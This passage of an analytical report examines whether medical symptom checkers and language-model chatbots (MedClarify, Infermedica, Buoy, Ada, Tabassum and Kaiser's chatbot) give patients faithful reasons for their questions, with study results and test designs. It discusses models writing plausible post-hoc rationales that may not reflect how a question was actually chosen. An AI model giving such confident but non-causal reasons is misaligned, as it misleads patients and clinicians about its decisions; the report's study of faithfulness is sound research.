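Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 written cases: 170 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, 129 from the MediQ dataset and 170 from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The main experiments used Llama 3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. A language model agent with access to the full case answered the questions in place of a real patient, and another agent judged whether the final diagnosis was correct.

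In the hardest test, MedClarify began with only the patient's demographics and main symptom. Wong and colleagues compared it with the same model diagnosing immediately from that information, and with a "naïve" version that asked questions without scoring them. They also tested the model on the complete case without letting it ask questions. The table shows how often the top diagnosis was correct.

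| Cases | No questions | Naïve questions | MedClarify | Complete case, no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Challenge | 8.7% | 28.0% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| MediQ | 26.0% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 50.4% |
| MedQA | 15.2% | 44.3% | 48.4% | 49.9% |

MedClarify's accuracy was on average 26.9 percentage points higher than that of the model that asked no questions, and close to the results for complete cases. Most of that gain came from asking questions at all, since MedClarify's lead over naïve questioning was 5.7 points. It also needed slightly fewer questions than naïve questioning, 8.96 per case against 9.81. With GPT-5.1 in place of Llama, its lead over naïve questioning on the MediQ cases was 2.3 points.

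The naïve version's success is a little surprising, because *MEDIQ*, the paper the MediQ cases come from, found that simply prompting leading models to ask questions made their clinical reasoning worse.

The 5.7 points may not all come from choosing better questions. Wong and colleagues present the two systems as differing only in how they select questions, but they also credit the Bayesian updates for the faster fall in MedClarify's entropy. They report that plain information gain, without the Div and Con terms, did worse. That version also lacked the Bayesian updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much those terms contribute.

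The simulated patients also gave clear answers and knew everything in the case file, including laboratory and imaging results. In one interview, MedClarify asked for the result of a cold agglutinin test (a blood test for certain antibodies), which someone using a symptom checker at home usually wouldn't know. When the researchers hid one type of information at a time in the Image Challenge cases, MedClarify's lead over naïve questioning was 22.8 points with imaging results hidden and 9.8 with laboratory results hidden. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may overestimate how well the system would do with real people, and they did not assess whether its questions were safe or appropriate.

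### What MedClarify could tell a patient

MedClarify doesn't show patients a reason for its questions, and its prompts forbid the model from revealing the suspected diagnosis. Wong and colleagues call the system interpretable because clinicians can follow the list of diseases and their scores from turn to turn. But a clinician reading that list would still have to guess why the system asked about one symptom and not another.

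The model also writes a short "thought" before each of the five candidate questions, including the four that the program does not select. Showing the patient this thought would not explain why the question was selected either, because the model writes it before the program scores the question.

A program could compose a faithful reason from its log of the scores. For the headache, it might read:

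> We compared five possible questions, and this one scored highest. A question about your scalp came second. Your answer should help us tell migraine from tension headache.

A tester could check each part. If they removed the winning question from the candidates and left the other scores alone, the program should ask about the scalp. The two simulated lists would show whether the answer shifts the scores of migraine and tension headache. This second check matters because a question that the model wrote to separate one pair of diseases may win by separating another. Even a brief label, such as the code that the symptom-checker company Infermedica uses for statistical relevance, can convey part of the reason.

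Pathfinder gave this kind of reason decades earlier, though to pathologists. In an example from Heckerman (1991), *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, the program recommends that the user look for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. A bar chart compares the two most likely diseases, early AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign enlargement of the lymph node. If the cells are absent, hyperplasia becomes almost ten times more likely relative to early AIDS, and if they are present, early AIDS becomes more than 100 times more likely relative to hyperplasia. The program also shows the cost of making the observation.

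The chart comes from the program's own probabilities, so it shows part of why the program chose the question, rather than just making a sensible remark about the cells. Heckerman notes that it leaves out the effect on all the other diseases. It also leaves out the harm weights that went into the recommendation. The team responded by sorting the diseases into two groups and comparing the groups. In *The Use of a Heuristic Problem-Solving Hierarchy*, Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues describe how they managed the complexity of Pathfinder's strategy to make its questions easier to explain.

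Explaining questions to patients raises a problem that didn't arise with pathologists. Naming the diseases a question helps distinguish would break MedClarify's rule against revealing suspected diagnoses, and it might influence the answer. Saying only that the question scored highest would be faithful but would tell the patient very little.

Even a complete log would not explain why the model listed those five diseases, gave them those scores or wrote those questions. If arteritis never makes the list, the model may never write a question about the scalp, and the log won't show why arteritis was left out. In MYCIN, a reader could trace a conclusion to a rule that someone had written, whereas MedClarify's numbers come from a neural network, as do the similarities between ICD chapters. A tester can still change the patient's age and see whether the list changes, but would need to repeat the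 test several times because the model's output can vary between runs on the same case.

*BED-LLM* suggests that much depends on these hidden steps. It also has a language model propose possibilities and questions, then asks the question with the highest expected information gain. Choudhury and colleagues tested it on Twenty Questions and on film preferences, not on patients. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it identified 93 percent of the animals in Twenty Questions. When they stopped filtering out animals that contradicted earlier answers, the figure fell to 25 percent, although the program still calculated the expected gain for every question.

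The direction of the calculation mattered too. *BED-LLM* assumes that a particular animal is correct and gets the model's probability for each answer, much as the headache example starts from the chance of a "yes" with each disease. MedClarify assumes an answer and has the model produce the diseases. Choudhury and colleagues tried both directions with Llama 3.3-70B, the model in MedClarify's main experiments. It identified 79 percent of the animals with BED-LLM's direction and 40 percent with MedClarify's. Diagnosis may be different, but the result is a reason to doubt that MedClarify's gains are accurate, even where a log records them correctly.

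Some systems leave the choice of question to the model's judgement. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faulty equipment. The agent looks for a question that separates rival causes but doesn't calculate information gain, so there is no score to cite when explaining its choice. Choudhury and colleagues also tested this approach by giving GPT-4o the same candidate questions and telling it to pick the most informative. It identified 70 percent of the animals, compared with 93 percent when the program calculated the gain. A model can therefore be wrong to tell a patient that its question is the most informative, even if it chose the question for that reason.

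## Infermedica and Buoy: reasons supplied by commercial symptom checkers

Infermedica and Buoy Health sell symptom-checking software that hospitals, insurers and other companies build into their own apps. Infermedica's or Buoy's servers choose the questions, and the client's app displays them. The app communicates with the servers through an API, a set of requests that one program can send to another. Both APIs let the app request the reason for a question, so a patient who taps "why?" may read an explanation that depends on the work of both the client and the vendor.

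The companies' developer documentation only outlines how their systems choose questions, so an outsider can't compare a reason with the rule that produced it, as a reader of MYCIN's rules could. The documentation does show what kinds of reasons each system can give.

### Asking Infermedica for a reason

At each turn of an Infermedica interview, the app sends the patient's details to the /diagnosis endpoint (an address for one kind of request) and gets back the next question and a list of possible conditions. Infermedica describes its API as stateless, meaning it doesn't track the interview, so the app has to resend the whole case every time.

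To get the reason for a question, the app sends the same data to a second endpoint, /rationale. The reply contains a code for the type of reason, a list of observations (Infermedica's term for symptoms, risk factors and laboratory results) and a list of conditions. Infermedica's *Rationale* suggests showing patients the reason to improve their understanding of the system and their confidence in it.

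In Infermedica's example, a 25-year-old woman has reported joint pain. The reply contains the code r6 and lists joint pain as the only observation, with no conditions. Code r6 means the question concerns the most important observation directly related to something the patient has already reported.

The reply doesn't include the question itself, which the app already has from /diagnosis, so the app could easily pair a question with the wrong reason. If it added the woman's latest answer to the case before requesting the reason, the reply would presumably explain the next question instead of the one she asked about. The mistake might go unnoticed, because both questions could well relate to joint pain. The app also has to send the same optional settings with both requests, since some of them affect which questions the engine (Infermedica's reasoning software) asks.

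### What the codes mean

| Code | Why the engine chose the question | What the reply names |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | It has the highest "inferred statistical relevance" | The observation in question and the related conditions in the ranking |
| r1 | A custom rule applied | Depends on the rule |
| r2 | It concerns a predefined key symptom that is relevant to a likely enough condition | The symptom and the condition |
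| r3 | It is mandatory for a condition that is probable enough | The condition |
| r4 | It concerns a risk factor that may significantly change the relevance of the conditions | The risk factor and the condition it matters most to |
| r5 | No longer in use | Nothing |
| r6 | It is the most important observation directly related to the patient's evidence | The evidence it relates to |

If /rationale works as Infermedica describes, each code identifies the part of the selection procedure that produced the question, so the code is a short causal account. A patient who got r3 would learn that the engine always asks this question once a certain condition looks probable.

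The codes differ in how well they explain why the system chose one question over another. Code r0 makes the comparison directly, since it means the question scored highest for statistical relevance. But Infermedica's list of codes doesn't define statistical relevance, so a client can't safely translate r0 as "this question should reduce our uncertainty most". The score might be expected information gain, or it might include other factors, as MedClarify's does.

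Code r3 explains why a question qualified, but other questions may have qualified too. Suppose migraine and giant cell arteritis were both probable enough, and each had a mandatory observation. Code r3 would fit either question, so a patient couldn't learn from it why the one about arteritis came first. The list of codes also doesn't give the order in which the engine tries the reasons.

Code r1 covers several reasons that a patient would regard as quite different. Infermedica says that the code has four variants but describes only three. In the first, medical experts consider the observation important and its relevance is high enough. In the second, the answer is needed to raise the engine's confidence in several key conditions. In the third, the observation is a more detailed version of one that is already relevant. For example, Infermedica's *Engine API v3*, a technical specification,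 lists lower abdominal pain under abdominal pain.

An app can recognise the variant about several conditions because the reply lists them. The other two variants look alike because each reply contains one observation and no conditions. To tell them apart, the app would have to check whether that observation is the one in the question or the broader one above it. An app that skipped this check could show "Our medical experts consider this important" for every r1, but the sentence would sometimes be false. "A special rule led to this question" would always be true, but the patient would learn almost nothing from it.

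The specification also allows a code r7, which the list doesn't explain, and a reply with no code. A carefully designed client would show no reason in either case. If it showed a stock sentence about the symptom instead, the patient would see a post-hoc rationale in the same place as the real reasons, and probably in the same format.

None of the published codes refers to emergencies. Infermedica handles red flags through a different endpoint, and its client guide, *Endpoints that improve user experience and interview accuracy*, presents them as an optional extra screen. A client could faithfully explain a question on that screen by saying that it checks for warning signs. But the client couldn't infer the same reason from r2 just because the key symptom is alarming.

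### From a code to a sentence

The reply from /rationale contains no sentence for the patient, so the client has to write one. For the woman with joint pain, it might be:

> You told us that you have joint pain. Of the related things we could ask about, this is the most important.

This keeps the comparison in r6. The shorter "We ask because you have joint pain" would be true but would drop the comparison. "We ask because we suspect arthritis" would go beyond the reply, which names no condition. The engine might have arthritis high on its list, but the client has no evidence from the code that arthritis led to the question.

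Fixed codes prevent some kinds of invention. Once a client has written and checked a sentence for each code, the app only has to fill in the names of symptoms and conditions, whereas Infermedica's newer free-text record of its reasoning can contain a summary in any words. Because the list is fixed, a tester can also check every sentence a patient could see. However, the reasons can be no more precise than the codes, and the sentences are accurate only if the client understands what each code means.

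Another example in the specification shows how a true reason can cover only part of a question. A 30-year-old man has had a severe headache for 30 days. The engine asks which of four things make it worse: mornings, stress, bending down or physical activity. For the same case, the example reply from /rationale has the code r0 and names only physical activity, with migraine, tension-type headaches and cluster headaches as the related conditions.

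If the man wants to know why the app asked about stress, this reply doesn't help. The engine may have included stress simply because it belongs in the same group of questions, which would be a different selection reason. The app could either say that the reason applies to physical activity or add that the other items came with it, if Infermedica confirmed that they did. (The examples may not come from a single run, since the reply from /diagnosis lists only migraine as a possible condition.)

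Infermedica separates the reason for a question from help with understanding it. Clients can switch on "explanations", which add a description of what the question means or instructions for answering it. Such a description would have helped the user who puzzled over the word "stable" in Swartout's digitalis program. For the headache patient, an explanation might describe how to check whether the scalp is sore. It could be clear and medically correct without giving a reason for the question.

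Another endpoint, /explain, explains results. Infermedica's *Explain* gives the example of a 40-year-old man with chest pain. The endpoint's response lists the evidence that supports a particular condition, including severe pain and pain on exertion, and the symptoms he wasn't sure about, such as stabbing pain. An app can use this response to show "reasons for" and "reasons against" a condition at the end. It shouldn't reuse those reasons to explain an earlier question, because they can include answers the patient gave after that question.

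### When the engine changes

A code's reliability depends on its connection to the procedure it describes. Infermedica's *Changelog* shows that the company works on the two separately. In June 2024, it reorganised the parts of the engine that supply data to /rationale and /explain. It changed how the engine chooses questions in August 2024, and again in January, March and May 2025. The entries for those later updates don't mention /rationale, though a changelog may leave out small adjustments. The published list of codes is also identical to the one in an older version of the documentation, Infermedica's *Engine API*.

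The January 2025 update shows how a list of codes can become outdated. The engine should now check for more specific causes of common symptoms before ending an interview with a vague result such as "Unspecific Cough". A patient might therefore get an extra question to avoid a vague result, and none of the published codes describes that reason. It might come under the missing variant of r1, or under r7, or /rationale might return a code that fits less well.

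After an update, a familiar code can also give the wrong reason. The May 2025 update changed how the engine asks about risk factors, which r4 covers. Suppose the developers had changed the selection procedure but left an old test for r4 in the code behind /rationale. A patient asked about smoking might then be told that the answer could greatly change the likely causes, when the engine had chosen the question for another reason. Canned text in the old expert systems could go out of date in the same way.

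Infermedica reported that its August 2024 update would not affect the engine's final triage advice or its ranking of conditions. A test that compared only those outputs before and after the update could pass even if the reasons no longer matched the questions.

After each update, Infermedica's engineers could run a fixed set of cases, log which part of the selection procedure picked each question, and compare the log with the code from /rationale. The set would need at least one case for every code and every variant of r1, or a fault in a rarely used rule could go unnoticed. The engineers would also need to check the names in the reply, because a reply that correctly gives r3 but names the wrong condition still gives a wrong reason.

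Clients can't see the log, but the stateless API makes counterfactual tests fairly easy, because a tester can resend a case with one fact changed without repeating the interview. To test r6, they could take a patient with joint pain and a cough, remove the joint pain, and see whether the question about joints disappears. If the question stays but its code changes to r0, the joint pain may still have been the original reason, with the question now chosen for its high score instead.

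For r4, the tester could send the case once with the risk factor present and once with it absent, then compare the rankings from /diagnosis. If the rankings were nearly the same, the claim that the answer could change them significantly would look doubtful. Code r0 is harder to check from outside because the documented replies don't include scores for the questions that weren't chosen. The client should also reread its own sentences after an update to see whether they still fit the codes, whoever runs the tests.

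### Buoy's sentence about a condition

Buoy's endpoint is also called /explain/, but unlike Infermedica's endpoint of that name it explains questions. Its reply contains a diagnosis and a list of "predictors", which are facts about the patient. Buoy Health's *Questions* invites clients to put them into the sentence that Buoy uses in its own public symptom checker:

> This question is about *diagnosis*, which can cause your *predictors*, among other things.

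In Buoy's example, the diagnosis is "mild frostbite of the upper limbs". The predictors are abnormal coldness of the affected body part and "exposure to the freezing cold". When the app fills in the sentence, it tells the patient that frostbite can cause their exposure to the cold.

The error comes from the template. Its sentence works for the first predictor, because frostbite can make a hand abnormally cold, but it reverses cause and effect for the second, because exposure to cold causes frostbite. "This question is about mild frostbite, which we are considering because your hand is cold and you have been out in freezing weather" would correct the medical error. It would also make a stronger claim about the program, that those two facts led it to consider frostbite, and Buoy would have to confirm that claim.

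Buoy's original sentence links a condition to what the patient has reported. This gives the question a medical purpose but doesn't explain why the app chose it over others. For example, a 67-year-old with a headache might see "This question is about giant cell arteritis, which can cause your headache, among other things." The same words would fit a question about the scalp or about jaw pain on chewing, whether the app chose it using a score, a rule or a fixed list.

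Buoy Health divides an interview into three modes, each with a different reason for asking questions. The input mode collects basic details and clarifies the complaint, for example by asking whether chest pain is getting better or worse. The protocol mode screens for emergencies, and the differential mode narrows down the possible causes. The /explain/ endpoint works only in the protocol and differential modes, so it gives no reasons for the questions that clarify the complaint.

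In Buoy's protocol mode, the combination of older age and chest pain triggers questions that quickly screen for a heart attack. In its differential mode, Buoy might instead ask about the heart because the answer would help separate two likely causes. The suggested sentence would be the same in both cases, because Buoy's template has blanks for the condition and the symptoms but none for the type of reason. Infermedica's codes do distinguish some types of reason.

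The client's app could supply part of the missing explanation, because it has to tell Buoy when to move from one mode to the next. It could add "We are checking for emergencies first" during the protocol mode and "We are now trying to narrow down the cause" during the differential mode. Both messages would come from the structure of the interview, but they wouldn't explain why one emergency question came before another.

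The documentation also doesn't explain how /explain/ picks the diagnosis when a question is relevant to several. It may return the condition that led Buoy to ask, or it may look up a condition related to the question afterwards and then find matching symptoms in the patient's answers. The first method would make the sentence part of a causal account, and the second would make it a post-hoc rationale, even if the patient saw the same words.

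A tester could look for the difference by changing an earlier answer. Buoy deletes the questions that came after the changed one and may then ask different ones. In the frostbite case, the tester could say that the patient had not been out in the cold. If the same question came up again, with the same diagnosis and only one predictor, the exposure would look less like a cause of the question. The result wouldn't be conclusive, since the cold hand alone might have been enough to trigger the question.

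Buoy's sentence also names a condition before the patient has answered, which MedClarify's prompts forbid. Infermedica lets its clients decide whether to include the conditions that /rationale returns.

Buoy still seems to offer the feature. Buoy Health describes it in its documentation and lists no withdrawal in its record of API changes. The profile *Buoy Health* in API Evangelist, an independent catalogue of APIs, includes instructions for AI assistants called "Explain why Buoy asked a question". Whether patients see the sentence depends on the client. Banner Health, an American hospital group, uses Buoy for the symptom checker in its app but doesn't mention reasons for questions in the app's description.

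There appears to be no published validation of either Infermedica's or Buoy's reasons for questions.

### What Ada shows

Ada, a symptom checker from the Berlin company Ada Health, explains its results. The consumer magazine Which? (2021) found that it showed which of the user's symptoms related to each condition, and how many people in 100 with the same symptoms had that condition. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Ada's co-founder Claire Novorol called it a "white box" system, in which people can see how the technology reached any suggestion.

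That description is about suggestions, not questions. Ada Health's *Ada Assess Instructions for Use* (2026) describes a sequence of questions intended to identify possible causes, followed by a report listing present and absent findings, likely conditions and advice on where to seek care. The instructions don't mention a reason for individual questions.

Ada Health tests each update of its medical reasoning module on many written cases. It checks whether the suggested conditions are accurate and whether the advice is too lenient or too cautious, and releases the update only if the results meet set limits. The instructions describe no equivalent check on explanations.

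## Chatbots that write their own reasons for a question

Infermedica's codes and Buoy's template limit the reasons a patient can see. A chatbot built on a language model can write a new reason for each question and fit it to what the patient has typed. It might tell the 67-year-old, "You said this headache feels different from your usual ones, so I'd like to know whether your scalp is sore." Nobody at the company wrote or checked that sentence beforehand. Whether it gives the true reason the question was selected depends partly on when the model wrote it.

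### Question first or reason first

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token from the developer's instructions, the conversation and its reply so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Earlier text can therefore influence later text, but not the other way round.

If the developer's instructions ask for the reason first, the model might write that a new headache after 50 could mean inflamed arteries, and then ask about combing. The reason was already in the text when the model wrote the question, so it could have influenced the choice. But the patient's age and headache were in the text too, and might have led to the same question whatever reason the model wrote. A tester can check by changing "inflamed arteries" to "migraine" in the reason and letting the model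 continue. If it still asks about combing, the written reason probably made little difference.

Having a chatbot write its reason before its question can also change what it asks. A model that has just written about arteries may ask something it wouldn't have asked otherwise, so a developer who adds reasons to a working chatbot needs to test its questions again.

Some evidence links what a model writes before a question to what it asks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, gave models logic puzzles with missing facts and let them request one fact per turn. When a model's first request didn't help, the model was more likely to recover on the next turn if most of the facts it had mentioned in its opening reasoning were ones it needed. This is only a correlation. Whatever led a model to mention the right facts may also have led it to request them, without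 the written reasoning having any effect.

If the model writes the question first, the written reason can't have caused it. The reason may still be accurate, since the model may be able to report some of what influenced its choice. But the model can also read its own question and write a sensible medical reason for it, as it could for a question from a textbook. A tester could replace the question about combing with one about jaw pain, then have the model write the reason. If the model explained the substitute just as confidently, that would show it can write such reasons for questions it didn't choose. The original reason might still be true, but its confident wording would no longer be evidence for it.

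A developer can also request the reason in a separate call, perhaps only when the patient taps "why?". The model that answers may not be the one that asked the question, and it starts from whatever text the developer sends. If it gets only the transcript, its explanation is a guess, because it doesn't have the scores or rules behind the question. If it also gets a log of how the question was selected, it can give the actual reason, though it can still misreport it. By then the transcript may include the patient's answer, which played no part in choosing the question.

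Patients can't tell from the screen whether the model wrote its reason before or after the question, because an app can display the two in either order. Many recent models also reason at length before they reply, often hidden from the user, so a model may have worked out both the question and the reason before showing either. And if another program makes the final choice, as MedClarify's formula does, writing the reason first doesn't make it the reason the question was selected.

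### A chatbot that waits for eight symptoms

*Towards Explainable Conversational AI for Early Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (Tabassum and Kaiser, 2025) describes a chatbot that tells users why it is asking each follow-up question. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and covers 14 conditions, including tuberculosis, malaria and migraine. For each condition, it has a list of six to ten symptoms, which the researchers collected from the World Health Organization and other medical sources.

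The user describes the problem in free text. GPT-4o picks out the symptoms and puts them into standard terms, and the program compares them with its lists. An exact match adds the symptom's full weight to a condition's score, and a looser match in meaning adds 60 percent of it. If the user denies a symptom, the conditions that include it lose points.

To choose the next question, the program ranks the conditions and checks the leading ones for symptoms it hasn't asked about yet. If there are none, it searches the symptom lists for all 14 conditions. It then selects the "most informative" symptom and justifies the choice. Tabassum and Kaiser list a prompt for this selection but no formula for how informative a symptom is, so the choice seems to depend on GPT-4o's judgement. In their description, the selection comes before the justification, but they don't specify whether GPT-4o produces both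 in one call.

In one of their examples, the chatbot asks about chest pain and links the question to tuberculosis. After the user says no, the screen shows tuberculosis falling to 19 percent and viral fever rising to 27 percent. These figures come from the program's own scores, so the user can see how the answer changed the ranking, but no comparable number supports the justification for the question.

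The program keeps asking until the user has confirmed at least eight symptoms or it has asked 20 questions. Then it asks about laboratory tests for the three leading conditions.

Imagine a patient who has confirmed six symptoms and is now on the fourteenth question, which is about chest pain. "Chest pain can be a sign of tuberculosis" gives the question's medical purpose. It may also be part of the reason the program asked about chest pain and not, say, night sweats. It doesn't explain why there is a fourteenth question at all. The program is still asking because six is less than eight, and a medical reason would not disclose that. A developer could add the missing part without a language model, because the program already has the numbers:

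> You have confirmed six symptoms. We keep asking until you have confirmed eight or answered 20 questions.

One drawback is that an impatient patient would learn that saying "yes" ends the interview sooner.

The rule made interviews much longer in Tabassum and Kaiser's tests, which used 84 synthetic patients they had generated with ChatGPT. Each patient had only about six or seven symptoms, so the program could seldom confirm eight, and it asked 19.69 questions on average. When the researchers capped the interview at ten questions, the program ranked the correct condition first in 89 percent of cases instead of 90, a difference of one patient. The second ten questions therefore came largely from the rule and barely improved the result, but a user who read a medical reason beside each of them could not have known this.

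The researchers' ablations also show that one stopping rule can mask the effect of another. An earlier version of the program could not stop until it had reached 70 percent confidence and recorded eight symptoms. Lowering the symptom threshold from eight to two barely changed the average number of questions, which was 19.71. When they made the same change after removing the confidence threshold and a minimum of ten questions, the average fell to 11.75 and accuracy fell to 60 percent.

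Tabassum and Kaiser considered the confidence threshold redundant because setting it at 60 or 80 percent made no difference, but they tried those settings with the eight-symptom rule in force. With the symptom threshold at two, interviews averaged nearly 20 questions. The minimum of ten questions can't account for that, so something else was keeping the interview going. A tester who changed only one rule at a time could therefore have concluded that neither rule mattered, as with the backup rule for new headaches.

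The justification for a particular symptom can also go wrong late in the interview. Once the program has used up the symptoms of the leading conditions, it chooses from all the remaining symptoms. If GPT-4o still linked the question to tuberculosis, the link might be medically correct, but it would not be why the program chose that symptom.

### When the model decides whether to ask

Some systems let the language model decide whether to continue. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) separated this decision from the choice of question. They showed models 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic cases. In the first call, the model chose whether to diagnose, ask for more information or refer the case to a clinician. If it chose to ask, a second call listed the remaining questions without their answers, and the model picked one.

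Qwen 3.8 27B, an Alibaba model, chose to ask for more evidence in half of the complete cases, where it had already seen everything. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 6 percent and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Terra in 2 percent. The models couldn't tell from the prompts how much evidence remained, so asking for more wasn't necessarily unreasonable. But the answer to a patient's question "why are you still asking?" would have differed by model, even with identical evidence.

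Yang and Wu also compared the questions Qwen picked with questions drawn at random from the same list. Qwen diagnosed 43.8 percent of cases correctly after its own question and 38.1 percent after the random one, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison used only one random question per case, so it may have missed a real advantage. Still, the result gives little support for a chatbot's claim to patients that it has picked the most useful question. Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested models on logic puzzles. The models rarely classified an incomplete puzzle as complete, but they often failed to identify which facts they needed, even when the researchers told them how many.

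When a chatbot decides whether to ask another question in one call and chooses the question in a second, each decision has its own reason. A model that explains its choice in the second call has not explained the decision to continue, which it made before it received the list of possible questions.

### What 17 physicians rated

A later revision of Tabassum and Kaiser's paper adds a June 2026 survey of physicians from hospitals in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The researchers approached 20 physicians with at least six years' experience. After trying the chatbot in a simulated consultation, 17 of them completed a questionnaire, rating 18 items from 1 to 5.

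The physicians rated the relevance of the follow-up questions 4.29 on average, and the logic and justification of the explanations 4.24. Every physician gave both items a 4 or a 5. Of the 306 ratings across all items, ten were 3 and none was lower. The physicians were more reserved about using the system in healthcare in future, with six answering "yes" and eleven "possibly".

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the ratings of the explanations measure plausibility. A physician can judge whether chest pain is relevant to tuberculosis, but can't tell from using the chatbot whether tuberculosis led the program to ask about it. The explanation would deserve the same rating if the program had asked about chest pain only because it was the last symptom on the list. No item covered whether the stated reason matched how the program chose the question, and the physicians could not have answered such an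 item.

The scores also vary too little to show that the physicians could tell better explanations from worse ones. Tabassum and Kaiser acknowledge that the physicians knew they were rating the research team's own system, which may have made them generous. The team could have tested the ratings by giving some physicians reasons from a model that had seen only the question and not the ranking of conditions. If those reasons had also scored 4.24, the rating would have had nothing to do with how the program chose its questions.

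Tabassum and Kaiser acknowledge that the faithfulness of the model's reasoning "remains unverified" and that its explanations may not reflect its actual decision process.

### Infermedica's record for clinicians

Infermedica now has a second product, Conversational Triage, in which patients describe their problem in their own words. Infermedica's *Quickstart* explains that the server stores the conversation, which the older API doesn't do, along with a structured assessment containing the evidence, the possible conditions and a recommendation.

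For each completed turn, the client can request a record of the reasoning. According to Infermedica's *Reasoning*, this shows what the assistant knew at that point and "why it asked what it asked". It contains the conditions under consideration with their probabilities, the evidence, and sometimes a summary in free text. In Infermedica's example, the evidence is a headache, migraine has a probability of 0.42, and the summary reads:

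> Headache is currently the strongest reported evidence, so the next question focuses on duration.

The record is a snapshot from the time of the turn, so a reviewer can see the differential as it was then, without the later answers that make an early question seem better justified than it was. The client requests the record by the turn's identifier, which makes it harder to pair a question with the reason for a different one, as could happen with the older API.

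Infermedica suggests comparing the records of consecutive turns to see how the differential changed. If migraine rose from 0.42 to 0.60 after the patient said how long the headache had lasted, a reviewer would know that the answer mattered, but not whether the system had asked because it expected such a change.

The word "so" in the summary implies a cause that the structured part of the record doesn't support. Headache is the only piece of evidence in the example, so it is necessarily the strongest, and it would have been an equally good reason to ask about severity or location. The record contains no scores for those questions.

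How far a clinician can trust the word "so" depends on what writes the summary, which Infermedica's documentation doesn't specify. The title of Infermedica's *Launching Conversational Triage* describes the product as combining language models with Bayesian models, which use probabilities to weigh evidence. If the software fills in a template from a log of how it selected the question, the summary could be a faithful causal account. If a language model is given the question and the evidence and writes a sensible connection between them, the summary is a post-hoc rationale. The summary can also be empty, leaving the reviewer with the conditions and evidence but no stated reason.

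Infermedica intends the record for clinicians and audits and advises against showing it to patients mid-conversation. A patient who saw it would learn that migraine stood at 42 percent before answering the next question, which could influence their answer. For the older API, however, Infermedica suggests showing patients the reasons from /rationale.

The final recommendation has a separate field for why the interview stopped. A rule like the eight-symptom threshold could appear there, though only after the last question.

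Healthdirect's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust* describes a service that combines ChatGPT's conversational abilities with Infermedica's triage technology. In such a system, a patient who types "why do you ask?" might get a reply from the language model even if the triage software chose the question. That reply could be reliably faithful only if the triage software had passed its reason to the language model.

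### Choosing evidence and recognising it afterwards

Researchers have mostly judged question-asking models by their diagnoses. MediQ, the source of some of MedClarify's test cases, gives a model an incomplete case and lets it ask for more information. But a right answer on MediQ doesn't necessarily mean the model asked good questions. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 30 billion parameters got roughly 60 to 70 percent of the cases right from the opening information alone.

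AMIE, Google's language model for diagnostic conversations, has done well by this standard. Tabassum and Kaiser report that it diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians and that specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. They criticise it for not showing how individual symptoms contribute to its diagnoses. Showing this would help to explain a diagnosis but not the questions that led to it, because AMIE has to choose each question before it knows whether the patient has the symptom.

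Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested how much this difference matters. The main experiment used 181 cases that the model DeepSeek V3.2 had diagnosed correctly when given all the information. This time, the model started with only the patient's initial complaint and requested one piece of information at a time. A matching program compared the wording of each request with the facts in the case and returned at most one fact. After each request, the model made a diagnosis in a fresh call, using the facts gathered so far.

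For comparison, Ling showed the model all the facts in the case, but not the diagnosis, and had it rank the six most useful. Another fresh call then made a diagnosis from the top-ranked facts. The table shows how often the diagnosis was correct.

| Facts the model had | After 3 requests | After 6 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Those it obtained by asking | 33.1% | 42.0% |
| The same number, picked in hindsight | 63.0% | 70.7% |
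| One per request, picked in hindsight | 73.5% | 75.7% |

The middle row is there because many requests produced nothing new. Over six requests, 25.3 percent returned a fact the model already had and 16.0 percent matched nothing in the case. Three requests therefore yielded only 2.09 facts on average. Having fewer facts explains part of the gap, but even with equal numbers, the facts the model picked in hindsight were far more useful.

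The matching program caused some of the failed requests. In one case, a 22-year-old man had a swollen, painful ring finger. When the model asked for a blood count and markers of inflammation, the program returned his blood pressure, which counted as a new fact. When the model later asked about fever and how he had injured himself, the program found no match, although the case recorded that his finger had caught in another player's jersey. The model ranked that fact first in hindsight. A real patient would probably have mentioned it when asked.

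Wording wasn't the whole problem. In 120 of the cases, Ling replaced free-text requests with a menu of 103 things to ask about, but accuracy after three requests was 31.7 percent with either method, against 75.0 percent in hindsight. The gap also appeared when Ling ran four models on the same 59 cases, ranging from 8.5 to 23.7 points. Only the smallest gap, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, could have been due to chance.

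The gap doesn't measure how much better the model's questions could have been, because in hindsight the model had the answers. It could work out the likely diagnosis from the complete case and then pick the facts that pointed to it. Before asking, it had to allow for every answer the patient might give. In the earlier headache example, asking about light was the best choice by expected information gain, but a "no" left the program slightly less certain than before. Someone who saw only that answer might wrongly call the question a waste. Ling also cautions that the results don't show how much of the gap a system could close when it has to choose its requests without knowing the answers.

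The study does show that recognising useful evidence and choosing what to ask for are different abilities, and that a model can be much better at the first. This matters when a model explains its question after the patient has answered. A chatbot that reads the whole transcript and explains how the jersey accident points to a torn tendon is recognising useful evidence, which models are good at. Its explanation may be convincing, but that is no evidence that the same thinking led to the question.

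Ling's study is not evidence that models give false reasons, because it reports no analysis of the brief rationales its prompt asked for after each request. A model can choose a poor question and explain it faithfully. While DeepSeek was asking about the swollen finger, its leading diagnosis changed from a skin infection to an infected joint. "I want a blood count because I suspect an infection" might well have been the true reason for its request. A doctor reading that could have seen that the model was on the wrong track and asked the man how he hurt his finger.

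## Two experiments that removed the findings a medical model cited

At least three teams have used ablation to test whether language models explain their medical answers faithfully. All three tested explanations of answers to exam questions, not explanations of questions put to patients. An exam question gives the model the whole case at once, so the model never has to decide what to ask. But the text contains the findings the model cites, so researchers can remove one and see whether the answer changes.

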